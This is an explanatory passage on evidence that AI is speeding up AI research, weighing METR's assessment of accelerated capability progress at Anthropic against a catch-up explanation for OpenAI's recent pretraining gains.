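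Research automation is the input for which past technologies are the poorest guide, because technologies such as solar panels don't help design their own improvements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

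The cause of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence that AI was the cause. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much the redacted evidence should change their estimates.

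*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation for a recent, sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, but considers it the one that other explanations have to improve on.

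The two explanations could both be true, since they concern different companies, but they lead to different forecasts. A company that is catching up will slow down once it has used up its backlog of ideas and its spare computing power. If AI is speeding up AI research, each better model should help produce the next one sooner, and the doubling time could keep shrinking.
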